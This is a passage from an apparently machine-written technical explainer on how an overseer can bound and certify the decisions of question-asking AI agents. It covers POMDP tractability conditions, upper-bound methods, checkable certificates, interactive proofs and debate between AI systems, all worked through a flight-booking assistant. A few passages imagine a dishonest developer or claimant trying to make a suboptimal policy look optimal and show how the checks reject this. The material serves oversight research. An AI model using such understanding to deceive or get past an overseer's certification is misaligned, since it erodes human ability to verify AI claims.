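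### Observations that let an agent forget

A problem can have too many distinct beliefs to list and still be easier than usual if old evidence soon stops mattering. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles*, build on a planning algorithm from their earlier work that relies on this. It requires the POMDP to be observable, which means that beliefs that differ must also predict different observations. Write Ob for the probabilities of the observations under belief b, and measure distances by summing absolute differences. The condition is that, for some κ above 0 and every two beliefs b and b′,

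‖Ob − Ob′‖ ≥ κ‖b − b′‖.

If the booking assistant received an answer at every step and each was correct with probability 0.8, κ would be 0.6. If the answers were correct only half the time, κ would be 0.

Suppose two assistants start with beliefs of 0.5 and 0.9 that the user wants the morning flight, and both hear the same ten answers, eight of which are "morning". Their beliefs rise to 0.9998 and 0.99997. Their initial difference has almost vanished, so a planner loses little by using only a recent window of actions and observations. With ten questions and two possible answers to each, there are 20^L windows of length L, however long the agent has been running.

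If the ten answers had split evenly, which has a probability of about 2.6 percent, the two beliefs would still be 0.5 and 0.9. Old evidence therefore fades on average but not in every history. Golowich and colleagues note that, even in an observable problem, there may be no small set of points close to every reachable belief. However, there is always a set of quasipolynomial size that is close on average under any given policy. This is enough for planning because the value of a policy is also an average.

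Quasipolynomial growth is faster than any polynomial but much slower than exponential growth. A typical example is n^(log₂ n), which is about 10³⁰ for n = 1,000, compared with about 10³⁰¹ for 2ⁿ. A matching lower bound rules out major improvement for observable problems in general, assuming the exponential time hypothesis, a standard conjecture that some logical problems take exponential time in the worst case.

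The same idea works for observations and states that vary continuously, such as a budget or a sensor reading. In *Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMPDs with Continuous Spaces*, Kara, Bayraktar and Yüksel (2025) group the observations into a finite number of ranges and plan with a window of recent ones. They bound the loss from grouping the observations. They also bound the loss from using a limited window, in terms of how quickly different starting beliefs converge. They describe earlier work on finite problems that assumed the best and the worst case for everything before the window. That approach is attractive for an overseer because it bounds the optimal value itself.

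### Agents that learn only when they ask

Observability requires an informative observation at every step, whatever the agent does. An assistant that learns only by asking can't meet this requirement, because it observes nothing about the user's preferences when it drafts an itinerary or waits. Its observation at those steps would be the same under any belief, so κ is 0.

Asking at every step usually doesn't help. An assistant that is sure the user wants a midday flight and one that is sure the user wants an evening flight both expect the answer "no" to "Do you prefer the morning?" More generally, a single question can satisfy the condition only if it has at least as many possible answers as there are hidden states. With 1,000 possible sets of preferences, a yes-or-no question has far too few. Asking a large set of questions at every step could work, but the agent would incur the penalty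 for all of them each time.

Penalizing each question also removes most of the benefit of forgetting. In the flight example, the ten answers that made the starting beliefs almost irrelevant would carry a total penalty of 0.50. The optimal policy never asks more than three questions, so a window long enough to be safe would contain the whole conversation. Forgetting is more useful for a robot whose sensors are always on.

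*Near-Optimal Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning with Partial Online State Information* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) studies agents that choose what to observe. The hidden state has d parts, such as the conditions of d wireless channels. At each step the agent queries some but not all of the parts, learns their exact values, picks one of the queried parts and acts on it. The whole state may then change. The agent doesn't know the probabilities of these changes and has to learn a good policy over many episodes.

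Shi and colleagues prove that exact answers do not make this easy in the worst case, even though the agent can query different parts at different steps and combine the results. With A actions and H steps per episode, learning an ε-optimal policy can take a number of episodes proportional to A^(H−1) / ε². In their construction, only one sequence of actions leads to a slightly better reward at the end, and the agent cannot learn from any earlier query whether it is on the right path, so it must in effect try every sequence. With ten actions, twelve steps and ε = 0.05, this means around 4 × 10¹³ episodes, up to a constant factor, and more computing power would not reduce the number.

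The construction depends on a state that changes as the agent acts. If a user instead has twelve fixed preferences and answers truthfully, twelve questions reveal them all. The result is therefore a concern for agents that affect the world while they ask questions, such as one negotiating a contract, when the model is still unknown. An overseer who already has the model doesn't need these episodes but still has to do the planning.

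Shi and colleagues also identify two kinds of problem that an agent can learn efficiently:

- The agent receives some noisy information about the parts it didn't query. A user who answers a question about budget might mention in passing that mornings are difficult.
- The parts change independently of one another, and the agent adapts its queries only in a restricted way.

In both cases, the total shortfall over K episodes grows no faster than √K, apart from factors that don't depend on K. The bound on the average shortfall per episode therefore shrinks like 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many episodes. However, the noisy observations have to be informative. Shi and colleagues point out that their lower bound still holds if the extra observations reveal nothing useful.

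### A hidden state that never changes

*Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a condition that a fixed preference satisfies. A POMDP is posterior-deterministic if the current state, the action and the observation together leave only one possible next state. The number of states the agent considers possible then never grows, so once it knows the state, it always knows it. The tiger problem qualifies if opening a door ends the game, because the tiger stays put while the agent listens. A user who changes their mind at random between questions, without giving any sign of it, would violate the condition.

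The algorithm by Fijalkow and colleagues approximates the best chance of ever reaching a goal by expanding the tree of beliefs and keeping a lower and an upper bound on the value. This is difficult because an agent can keep asking forever. Suppose the booking assistant can ask a colleague for free as often as it likes, but the colleague only guesses. The assistant's best chance of booking the right flight is 0.5. A straightforward search must allow that the next answer might reveal the right flight, so its upper bound stays at 1 however deep it goes.

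Fijalkow and colleagues solve this by looking for loops, which are sets of possible states and actions within which the agent can stay indefinitely. There are two cases:

- If the observations inside the loop distinguish some of the hidden states, the agent can learn which group the true state belongs to with as much confidence as it likes. The algorithm splits the belief accordingly.
- If they don't, the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs inside the loop, and what matters is how it leaves.

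The guessing colleague belongs to the second case. Since the assistant's belief never moves from 0.5, the algorithm can lower the upper bound to 0.5. The algorithm also discards very small probabilities, because unresolved branches could otherwise prevent the bounds from ever meeting.

The bound on the running time is triply exponential, and even the simplest such function, 2 to the power 2 to the power 2ⁿ, exceeds 10⁷⁷ at n = 3. An actual run could be much shorter, but the bound doesn't guarantee that it will finish in a reasonable time. The result also matters less when each question carries a fixed penalty or later rewards are discounted, because either condition already limits how far ahead the overseer has to look. It mainly shows that a certificate is possible in principle when questions are unlimited and carry no penalty.

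### Occasional full information

For an agent that works for the same person indefinitely, the natural measure of performance is the long-run average reward per step. No algorithm can approximate the best long-run average for every POMDP. Asadi, Chatterjee and Lurie (2026) show in *The Complexity of Approximating the Value in Revealing POMDPs with Long-Run Average Objectives* that an algorithm can do so for revealing POMDPs, in which the agent has some chance at every step of learning the new state exactly, whatever it does. Their motivating example is a set of unreliable sensors, each of which reports either the exact value or nothing.

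Each time the agent learns the state, its earlier uncertainty disappears. The algorithm uses these moments to turn an endless problem into one of reaching a goal. It first estimates the best average reward the agent can secure by staying within each loop of possible states. Then, whenever the state becomes known, it gives the agent the option to stop and take a gamble that succeeds with a probability equal to that average. The agent's best chance of winning a gamble is within the chosen error of the best long-run average reward in the original problem.

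The algorithm takes exponential time, and Asadi and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable in general. They start from the problem of deciding whether an agent with limited information can avoid danger forever, and change it so that the agent sometimes learns the state and sometimes returns to the start. The agent earns 1 for each safe step and nothing once it enters a dangerous state, which it can never leave. If it can avoid danger with certainty, the best long-run average is 1. If it can't, each return to the start gives it another chance to fail, so it eventually fails and its long-run average is 0. Distinguishing these two cases is EXPTIME-hard, so estimating the best long-run average to within any fixed error below 0.5 is also EXPTIME-hard.

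The voucher argument shows that checking a policy is just as hard. Suppose the agent can accept a steady income of 0.1 per step, but only at the start. Accepting is optimal if the original problem is worth 0, but falls 0.9 short of optimal if it is worth 1. EXPTIME is provably larger than P, so no polynomial-time test can always tell which case holds.

Few query problems are revealing. In the flight example, both answers are possible whatever the user wants, so no answer reveals the preference with certainty. The condition also requires a chance of learning the state under every action, so even exact answers don't satisfy it if the agent receives them only when it asks. An assistant could meet it if users sometimes volunteered exactly what they wanted. The long-run average is also a poor measure when the preference is fixed, because no finite number of questions affects it. An assistant that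 asked a thousand unnecessary questions on the first day could still count as optimal.

### Which conditions an overseer can afford

The table compares the conditions for an overseer who knows the model.

| Condition | Objective | Planning time | Met if the agent learns only by asking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few reachable beliefs | Discounted reward | Polynomial in the covering number | Depends on the questions |
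| Observable | Total reward over a limited horizon | Quasipolynomial | No |
| Revealing | Long-run average reward | Exponential | No |
| Posterior-deterministic | Chance of ever reaching a goal | Triply exponential | Yes, if the hidden state is fixed |

It is easy to check whether a model is revealing or posterior-deterministic, because both conditions concern single entries in its table of probabilities. But neither condition makes certification practical. Observability makes planning much faster than in the general case, though even quasipolynomial time can be too long. It suits agents that observe something useful at every step.

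For an assistant that only asks questions, the practical way to tell whether planning is tractable is to count the beliefs it could reach. With twelve yes-or-no questions that it can ask once each and 1,000 possible sets of preferences, there are at most 531,441 beliefs, one for each combination of questions asked and answers received. Computing the exact optimal value takes a few billion arithmetic operations, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. This works even if the answers are noisy or don't have diminishing returns. With thirty questions, the same calculation would take hundreds of millions of times as long, so the overseer would need an upper bound on the optimal value that it can compute without considering most of the beliefs.

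## How can the best achievable value be bounded in a particular case?

An overseer can compute an upper bound on the optimal value by solving an easier problem, in which the agent is given information that it would otherwise have to request. No policy can exceed this bound, and unlike the bound from diminishing returns, it doesn't require the answers to have any special property. In one published maze problem, such a bound is a tenth of a percentage point above the value of the best known policy, but in another standard test problem, it is still more than twice the best known policy's value after an hour of computing.

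### Pretending that the state becomes known

The simplest version is the QMDP bound, which assumes that the agent will know the hidden state exactly after its next step. Let V(s) be the optimal value for an agent that can see the state s. For each action a, a program computes

Q(b, a) = R(b, a) + γ · Σ_s′ p(s′ | b, a) · V(s′)

where R(b, a) is the expected immediate reward, γ is the discount and p(s′ | b, a) is the probability that the next state is s′. The bound is the largest of these numbers. It can't be below the optimal value, because an agent can always ignore extra information. It is also quick to compute, since planning is easy when the state is visible.

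The flight example has no discount, so γ is 1. Booking at once is worth 0.50. Asking carries a penalty of 0.05, and QMDP assumes that the assistant then knows the right flight and earns 1, so the bound is 0.95. This shows that the optimal policy, worth 0.78, is within 0.17 of the best achievable value, and that asking once, worth 0.75, is within 0.20. An overseer with a tolerance of 0.05 would have to reject both. The QMDP bound is tighter than the perfect-information bound only by the penalty for one question. If the assistant could also wait a step without penalty, the two bounds would be equal, because QMDP treats the state as known after any step, even if the agent asked nothing.

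Hauskrecht's fast informed bound delays the information by one step. After each action, the agent learns what the state was before that action. The program computes a number for every action and state,

α_a(s) = R(s, a) + γ · Σ_o max_a′ Σ_s′ p(s′, o | s, a) · α_a′(s′)

in which the next action a′ may depend on the observation o but not on the new state s′. It then averages α_a over the agent's belief and takes the best action.

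Krale, Koops and colleagues (2025), in *Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs*, compare such bounds on a small guessing game. The hidden state is x or y with equal probability, and a correct guess pays 1. The player may also wait, which reveals nothing and switches the state with probability 0.2. Waiting is useless, so the game is worth 0.50. With a discount of 0.95, the bounds are:

- QMDP gives 0.95, because the player waits once and then knows the state.
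- The fast informed bound gives 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, because the player learns the former state, which is still correct with probability 0.8.
- A two-step delay, which Krale and colleagues call the tighter informed bound, gives 0.68 × 0.95² ≈ 0.61.

If the hidden state never changes, knowing the earlier state is as good as knowing the present one, so the fast informed bound for the flight example is again 0.95. With a two-step delay, the assistant incurs the penalty for two questions, which lowers the bound to 0.90. In general, computation time rises steeply with the length of the delay. With ten actions and two possible observations, a two-step delay can take 20 times as long as a one-step delay, and a three-step delay 400 times as long again.

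Krale and colleagues computed these bounds for standard test problems and compared them with the best policy that a planning program found in 20 minutes:

| Problem | Hidden states | Best policy found | Fast informed bound | Two-step delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger behind one of two doors | 2 | 19.4 | 87.2 | 49.6 |
| Sharing a radio channel (Aloha) | 90 | 389 | 394 | 392 |
| Robot in a hallway (Hallway2) | 92 | 0.34 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
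| Robot collecting rocks, small | 201 | 16.9 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| Robot collecting rocks, large | 12,545 | 20.9 | 28.5 | 27.2 |

The bounds are loosest on the tiger problem, although it has only two states. That problem is hard only because the agent must give up reward to listen, and the bounds assume the agent gets the same information without listening. In the small rock problem, where all the uncertainty is about the initial quality of the rocks, the longer delay makes no visible difference.

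### Expanding the tree

An overseer can tighten any of these bounds by searching a few steps ahead and applying the bound only at the leaves of the search tree. *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space* (2013) describes this method.

 

The program places bounds on the beliefs at the edge and works backwards to the start, and in discounted problems a large enough finite tree brings the two bounds within any chosen distance of each other. For the flight example, with the QMDP bound at the edge:

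| Answers examined | Histories at the edge | Upper bound | Certified gap, optimal policy | Certified gap, asking once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.78 | 0 | 0.03 |

Each of the first two levels lowers the bound by the penalty for one question, because the assistant still learns the truth right after the next question. The bound becomes exact at the third level, where no questions remain. The number of histories doubles with each level.

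Much of this work is unnecessary. After two matching answers, booking is worth 0.94 and the QMDP bound is 0.95, so looking further could change the result by at most 0.01. After two conflicting answers, booking is worth 0.50 and the bound is still 0.95. A program that examines only the conflicting case finds that it is worth 0.75, and the upper bound at the start becomes

0.68 × 0.95 + 0.32 × 0.75 − 0.05 − 0.05 = 0.786.

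This certifies a gap of at most 0.006 for the optimal policy and 0.036 for asking once, so both now pass at a tolerance of 0.05.

### Searching until the bounds meet

*Heuristic Search Value Iteration for POMDPs* (Smith and Simmons, 2012) turned this kind of selective search into an algorithm called HSVI, which keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of every belief and represents the two in different forms.

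The program stores the lower bound as a list of vectors, each with one expected payoff per hidden state. Averaging a vector's entries, weighted by the probabilities in a belief, gives an expected payoff that the agent can achieve from that belief. The highest of these averages is the lower bound at that belief. The program stores the upper bound as a list of beliefs, each paired with a number that is at least the optimal value there. To bound the value at any other belief, the program writes that belief as a weighted average of listed beliefs and averages their numbers with the same weights. This is valid because the optimal value is a convex function of the belief. More than one set of weights may work, so the program solves a small optimization problem to find the set that gives the lowest bound.

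In the flight example, the list of three beliefs, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, gave an upper bound of 0.82 at the start. Averaging improves this bound once the list also includes the two beliefs in which the assistant is certain. The belief 0.94 is then a mixture of certainty, with weight 0.71, and the belief 0.8, with weight 0.29. The bound at 0.94 is therefore 0.71 × 1 + 0.29 × 0.8 = 0.94, which is exact, and the upper bound at the start falls to the true optimum of 0.78.

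HSVI starts with a crude lower bound, from always taking the same action, and an upper bound that assumes full knowledge of the state. It then repeats the following search:

1. At the current belief, it picks the action with the highest upper bound.
2. It picks the answer that contributes most to the remaining uncertainty. At depth t, the program tolerates a gap of ε / γᵗ, and it multiplies any excess over this amount by the probability of the answer.
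3. It moves to the resulting belief and continues until the gap there is tolerable.
4. It returns along the same path and updates both bounds at every belief.

The method converges because it picks the action with the highest upper bound. If that action is bad, further search lowers its upper bound until another action has a higher one. If the method instead picked the action with the highest lower bound, it could keep picking a bad action forever, since search can only raise that bound.

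The program stops when the gap at the initial belief is at most ε, and Smith and Simmons prove that its policy is then within ε of optimal. If someone interrupts the program earlier, the current gap is still a valid certificate. Their proof also limits the number of updates, but with a discount of 0.95, ten yes-or-no questions, an initial gap of 1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is about 4 × 10⁷⁸. The proof depends on the discount, which lets the program tolerate larger gaps at greater depths. For agents that try to reach a goal without a discount, *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024) shows that the full-knowledge bound and the updates remain valid.

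Solving an optimization problem for every upper bound is slow. An improved version of HSVI in *Point-Based POMDP Algorithms* (2012) avoids this step and starts from tighter bounds, which makes it up to 1,000 times faster. SARSOP, a widely used program by Kurniawati, Hsu and Lee, concentrates on beliefs like those an optimal policy would reach. For its upper bound, it mixes one listed belief at a time with beliefs in which the state is certain, and keeps the lowest result.

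On the tiger problem, SARSOP closes the gap in under a second, even though the initial bound is more than four times too high. However, neither a small number of states nor a good initial bound guarantees a quick answer. Krale and colleagues also tested SARSOP on a maintenance problem with 16 states, where it took 616 seconds to close the gap starting from the fast informed bound and 106 seconds starting from the two-step delay. On nine larger problems, the bounds had not met after an hour. The remaining gaps ranged from 9 to 156 percent of the lower bound when starting from the fast informed bound, and starting from the two-step delay reduced the largest gap to 135 percent.

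### Charging for hindsight

Information relaxation instead gives the decision-maker information about the future but subtracts a penalty for using it. Brown, Smith and Sun, and independently Rogers, developed the method for problems with a visible state. *Information Relaxation Bounds for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes* (Haugh and Ruiz Lacedelli, 2017) extended it to hidden states. A program simulates all the random outcomes of a run, then computes the best sequence of actions given those outcomes and the penalty. The average result over many runs is an upper bound on the optimal value.

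Without a charge, this bound can be very loose. Let ϑ(b) be any estimate of the optimal value at belief b. At each step, the program adds to the reward

E[ϑ(b′)] − ϑ(b′)

where b′ is the next belief and the expectation is over what the agent might have observed. A lucky observation therefore costs the decision-maker something, and an unlucky one earns a refund. For an agent without foresight, these amounts average zero, so the value of every genuine policy stays the same. The best decisions in hindsight must then do at least as well, on average, as the best genuine policy.

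Suppose the booking assistant sees all three answers in advance. The program pays it the probability that its booking is right, given the answers it chose to request, instead of 1 or 0. There are two cases:

- The first two answers agree, with probability 0.68. In hindsight, the best choice is to request both and book, for 0.94 − 0.10 = 0.84.
- The first two answers conflict, with probability 0.32. The best choice is to stop after the first, before the second spoils it, for 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75.

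The average is 0.81, already far below the QMDP bound of 0.95. Now let ϑ be the exact optimal value. The second answer leads to a belief worth 0.94 if it agrees and 0.75 if it conflicts, or 0.88 on average. Agreement therefore subtracts 0.06, and conflict adds 0.13. If the second answer agrees, the assistant ends up with 0.84 − 0.06 = 0.78. If it conflicts, the assistant now does best to request all three answers, which gives 0.80 − 0.15 + 0.13 = 0.78. Every run therefore gives the exact optimum of 0.78.

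If the estimate ϑ undervalues the tie by 0.05, the two cases come out at 0.76 and 0.81, and their average is still 0.78. Larger errors can loosen the bound but can't make it invalid.

A decision-maker who can ask many questions could reach a huge number of beliefs in each run. Haugh and Ruiz Lacedelli therefore simulate one sequence of beliefs under a fixed policy. They account for other actions by weighting the rewards by how likely those actions were to produce the same sequence. Each run then only requires calculations along that one sequence.

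They tested the method on a robot that starts in an unknown square of a maze and has ten moves to reach a goal. Its sensors miss a wall 10 percent of the time and report a nonexistent one 5 percent of the time. Each row below uses one of the earlier bounds both to choose the robot's actions and to set the charge:

| Bound used | Robot reaches the goal | Original upper bound | Gap after charging for hindsight | Computing time |
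|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMDP | 91.73% | 93.82% | 0.69 points | 7 minutes |
| Fast informed bound | 91.84% | 93.04% | 0.38 points | 8 minutes |
| Two-step delay | 91.96% | 92.64% | 0.10 points | 4 hours |

The charge removed between 67 and 85 percent of the original gap. Haugh and Ruiz Lacedelli prove that, with these estimates, the new bound is never worse than the original bound. The new bound is a statistical estimate, so the certificate holds with high confidence rather than certainty, but the sampling error in the maze was only a few thousandths of a percentage point.

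### Bounds that an independent program can check

An overseer may not trust the program that produced a bound. If it receives a claimed value U(b) for every reachable belief, it can check the claim without repeating the search. At each belief, U(b) must be at least the expected payoff of acting at once, and for every available question q with cost c it must satisfy

U(b) ≥ Σ_o p(o | b, q) · U(b′) − c

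where b′ is the belief after answer o. If all these inequalities hold in a problem with a limited number of questions, working backwards from the last question proves that no policy can beat U. Haugh and Ruiz Lacedelli call a function of this kind a supersolution, and they prove that QMDP and the fast informed bound qualify.

For the flight example, the list has ten entries, one for each combination of questions asked and lead. Suppose a developer wants the one-question assistant to look optimal and claims a value of 0.75 at the start. The entry after one answer is 0.83, and 0.83 − 0.05 = 0.78, which is more than 0.75, so the check fails. If the developer lowers that entry to 0.80, the check fails at the next level instead. The developer can't keep lowering entries, because the model fixes the payoffs at the end.

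The inequality must hold for every question the agent could ask. If the overseer checks only the action that a given policy takes, the list bounds only that policy's value, and a better policy could exceed that bound. Barrier certificates, which resemble the Lyapunov functions engineers use to prove stability, also normally apply to a single policy. They show that some function of the belief is unlikely to cross a threshold while that policy runs, which can establish that the policy is safe or performs well enough.

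Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, built a checker for such lists and proved its soundness in Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The checker handles problems with finitely many states, all of them visible. A query problem has this form if the overseer treats each reachable belief as a state. The method requires non-negative rewards, so the overseer would count question costs and wrong bookings as losses. In the flight example, the overseer would certify that no policy has an expected loss below 0.22.

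Rounding errors can invalidate a certificate. A planning program may compute values that are correct to six digits but violate an inequality in the last digit, and the standard method that Chatterjee and colleagues tested produced many invalid certificates for this reason. They fixed most of these by rounding every number in the safe direction and making the values change more gradually between iterations. Together, an exact method and the corrected one certified 396 of 447 test cases.

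Certificates usually took at most a minute to produce for problems with up to 100,000 states, but attempts usually ran out of time above ten million. The checker typically finished within 30 seconds for problems with up to a million states, a range that includes the problem with twelve yes-or-no questions and 531,441 beliefs. But the proof of the checker does not cover the software that builds the list of states from a description of the problem. An overseer would have to trust that step or verify the beliefs separately with Bayes' rule.

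When there are too many beliefs to list, the overseer can compute bounds for a smaller set and average them to bound the rest, as HSVI does. In the flight example, the beliefs 0, 0.5 and 1 alone give a bound of 0.89.

### Certifying that a policy passes a threshold

Formal verification tools often check whether a policy succeeds with at least a required probability, which is much easier than bounding the optimum. Once the overseer fixes a policy with a finite memory, no choices remain, and the agent and its environment together form a Markov chain, a process that moves between states with fixed probabilities. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs* converts the memory of a recurrent neural network into a finite set of memory states to produce such a chain, and notes that verification can scale to chains with billions of states. Verification can then replace a lower bound estimated by simulation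 with a guaranteed one.

*Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) combines such a check with an untrusted planner. The planner suggests actions after particular histories, and a learning algorithm generalizes them into a policy with finite memory. Storm, a program that verifies probabilistic systems, then computes whether the policy meets the threshold. If it doesn't, Storm returns a set of failing runs, and the algorithm looks for a point where the policy differs from the planner's suggestions and corrects the policy there. Planner errors cannot cause a false approval, because the guarantee comes entirely from the final check.

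One of their tests is a pure question-asking problem. Someone removes one card from a small deck, and the player can draw cards to gather evidence or guess which one is missing. For a deck of five, their program took 45 seconds to find a policy certified to win with probability above 0.5. Storm's search found a policy that wins with probability 0.85. The 0.5 certificate is correct, but it would also be correct for a policy whose probability of winning is almost 0.35 lower than that of Storm's policy.

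### What a wide gap means

A wide gap means that the policy is poor or the bound is loose, and an overseer can't tell which from the size of the gap alone. For both booking assistants, all or nearly all of the gap under QMDP comes from the looseness of the bound.

On the large rock-collecting problem, at least part of the gap came from the policy. After almost three hours, Smith and Simmons's program had a policy worth about 15.1. In tests by Krale and colleagues, SARSOP found one worth 20.9 in 20 minutes, so the earlier policy was at least 5.8 below the optimum. SARSOP's own gap on that problem was still 14 percent after an hour, which could again be due to a weak policy or a loose bound. In the maze, the policy based on QMDP had a certified gap of 0.69 points under QMDP's own bound. The best bound in the same experiment reduces this to 0.33, so more than half of the original gap came from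 the looseness of QMDP's bound.

The lower bound can also be far below the best achievable value. Chakraborty and colleagues tested Storm on robots that must avoid holes in a grid of 25 cells. Storm explored an average of 17.8 million beliefs, but its lower bound on the probability of staying safe was still 0, because it had no safe policy to follow from the beliefs where it stopped exploring. Another program took less than a hundredth of a second to find policies that use no memory and stay safe with a probability above 0.5.

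An overseer can learn more by searching for a better policy while tightening the upper bound. For the one-question assistant, the selective search above finds a policy worth 0.78 and an upper bound of 0.786, so the assistant's true gap is between 0.03 and 0.036. If the search finds no better policy and the upper bound stops falling, the overseer can't tell whether the assistant's policy is near-optimal. The hardness results imply that some problems will stay unresolved in this way with any feasible amount of computing.

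## Can a stronger, untrusted system prove the claim to a weak overseer?

A stronger system can prove to a weak overseer that no policy is worth more than a stated amount, if the claim is about an explicit answer model and the overseer can question the system. The overseer will then almost always reject a false claim, however powerful or dishonest the system is. But the system still has to do the hard planning, and the standard method does not work when the claim depends on what real people would answer.

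### Checking by questioning

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover defends a claim, and a weak verifier, here the overseer, questions the prover before accepting or rejecting the claim. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) states the two standard requirements. Completeness means the verifier very probably accepts a true claim if the prover follows the rules. Soundness means the verifier very probably rejects a false claim, whatever the prover does.

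*iSMC* (Czerner, Esparza and Winslow, 2026) gives a simple example. A prover claims that two networks of points and links are different, meaning that no relabelling of the points turns one into the other. The overseer secretly picks one of the two, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. A powerful enough prover can always tell if the networks differ. If they don't, the shuffled copy gives no clue, and the prover guesses right half the time. A false claim therefore has about a one in a million chance of surviving 20 rounds.

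Shamir proved in 1992 that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier (IP = PSPACE). With a limited horizon, checking the claim that no policy is worth more than 0.78 is a problem in PSPACE. An overseer can therefore check it by questioning the stronger system, even though such claims have no short written proofs in general unless NP = PSPACE. This gives the overseer an upper bound on the value of any policy, and it can estimate the value of the agent's policy by simulation.

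### Sum-check

Shamir's proof relies on two ideas, which the flight example can illustrate. Suppose a prover claims that three answers together identify the right flight with probability 0.896. Let xᵢ be 1 if answer i is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A correct answer is four times as likely as a wrong one, so the probability is a sum over eight patterns of answers, divided by 125. The sum should be 112, and its terms are the values of

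g(x₁, x₂, x₃) = (1 + 3x₁)(1 + 3x₂)(1 + 3x₃)(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃).

The first three brackets give each correct answer a weight of 4 and each wrong one a weight of 1. The last bracket equals 1 if at least two answers are correct and 0 otherwise. Turning a logical rule into a polynomial like this is called arithmetization. It lets the overseer test the prover by evaluating the polynomial at numbers other than 0 and 1.

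The sum-check protocol then removes one variable at a time:

1. The prover sends a polynomial s(x₁), which should be the sum of g over the four patterns of the other two answers. The correct one is 24x₁² + 56x₁ + 16. The overseer checks that s(0) + s(1) = 16 + 96 = 112.
2. The overseer picks a random number r₁. The prover must now show that s(r₁) is the sum of g(r₁, x₂, x₃) over the same four patterns.
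3. They repeat this for x₂ and x₃. Only the single value g(r₁, r₂, r₃) is left, and the overseer calculates it directly.

Suppose the prover claims 115 instead of 112. It can't send the correct polynomial, which would fail the first check. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so unless r₁ is one of them, the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. All arithmetic is modulo a large prime p. A false claim passes all three rounds with probability at most 6/p, or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for p = 2⁶¹ − 1.

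With three answers, the sum has only eight terms, and adding them up would be easier than holding this conversation. With 100 answers, the sum has 2¹⁰⁰ terms, but the conversation has only 100 rounds.

An optimal policy involves choices as well as chance, so Shamir's protocol works with logical formulas in which "there is" and "for every" alternate. It turns "for every value of y" into the product of the results for y = 0 and y = 1, and "there is a value of x" into a + b − ab, where a and b are the results for x = 0 and x = 1. Each of these steps can double the degree of the polynomial. A standard version of the protocol therefore adds steps that replace x² with x, which doesn't change the polynomial's values at 0 and 1.

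### What the honest prover has to do

An honest prover must in general add up exponentially many terms to compute the polynomials it sends. IP = PSPACE makes the answer quick to check, but it does not shorten the planning needed to find it.

When the planning is feasible, later protocols keep the prover's work close to the work of planning. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes one by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum for computations arranged in layers, where all the steps in a layer can run at the same time. The prover's time is polynomial in the total number of steps. Apart from logarithmic factors, the verifier's time grows only with the input length and the number of layers.

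Planning backwards from the last question has this form, because a program can evaluate in parallel all beliefs that have the same number of questions left. With twelve yes-or-no questions, there are up to 531,441 beliefs but only about twelve rounds of averaging and choosing. An overseer could therefore check the result with far less work than repeating the computation, as long as the layers follow a regular pattern that a short program can describe.

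If the overseer assumes that the prover can't break a cryptographic hash function, a protocol by Kilian reduces the overseer's work further. The prover publishes a short fingerprint of a long list, such as one giving an upper bound for every belief, and proves that the list passes all the required checks, so the overseer never has to read it.

### An interactive proof in a working program

Czerner and colleagues built a model checker, a program that decides whether the design of a system, such as a circuit, has a required property. They describe it as the first to certify its answers interactively. It solves the problem, then gives a verifier a record of the operations it performed. The verifier requests the values of certain polynomials at random points.

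The prover had up to 15 minutes per problem, and the verifier took at most 3.6 seconds. The probability of accepting a wrong result was at most 2.54 × 10⁻⁷, and a second run would reduce that to less than 10⁻¹³. Producing the proof took between 1 and 2.8 times as long as solving the problem. The solving step was on average 5.84 times slower than NuSMV, an established model checker that provides no such proof.

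The verifier's running time depends on the length of the record, which can be exponential in the worst case but is usually much shorter than the computation. The program handles only yes-or-no properties, so an overseer could not use it to bound an expected reward without changing it.

### Debating the flight example

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. They proved that if both sides play perfectly, a polynomial-time judge can settle any question in PSPACE this way. The judge follows only one line of argument out of an exponentially large tree.

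In the flight example, a claimant says that no policy is worth more than some number and a challenger disputes it. At each point in the debate:

1. The challenger picks an action. If the action is to book, the overseer calculates its expected payoff. The claimant loses if the payoff exceeds the number it has stated for that point, and otherwise the challenger loses.
2. If the action is to ask, the claimant states a number for each possible answer. The overseer averages these numbers, weighted by the probabilities of the answers, and subtracts 0.05. The claimant loses if the result exceeds the number it stated before.
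3. The challenger picks one of the answers, and the debate continues from there.

An honest claimant states 0.78 at the start, 0.83 after the first answer, and 0.94 or 0.75 after the second. No challenge to these values succeeds. A claimant that wants the one-question assistant to look optimal might instead state 0.75 at the start.

| Challenger's move | Numbers the claimant states | True values |
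|---|---|---|
| Ask the first question | 0.80 after either answer | 0.83 |
| Pursue "morning" and ask again | 0.94 if the answers agree, 0.66 if they conflict | 0.94 and 0.75 |
| Pursue the conflict and ask a third time | 0.71 after either answer | 0.80 |
| Pursue "morning" and book | None | 0.80 |

The overseer calculates that the final booking is worth 0.80, which exceeds 0.71, so the claimant loses. The claimant could have stated 0.75 for the conflict, but then it would have had to lower the number for two matching answers to 0.90. The challenger would have booked in that case for a payoff of 0.94.

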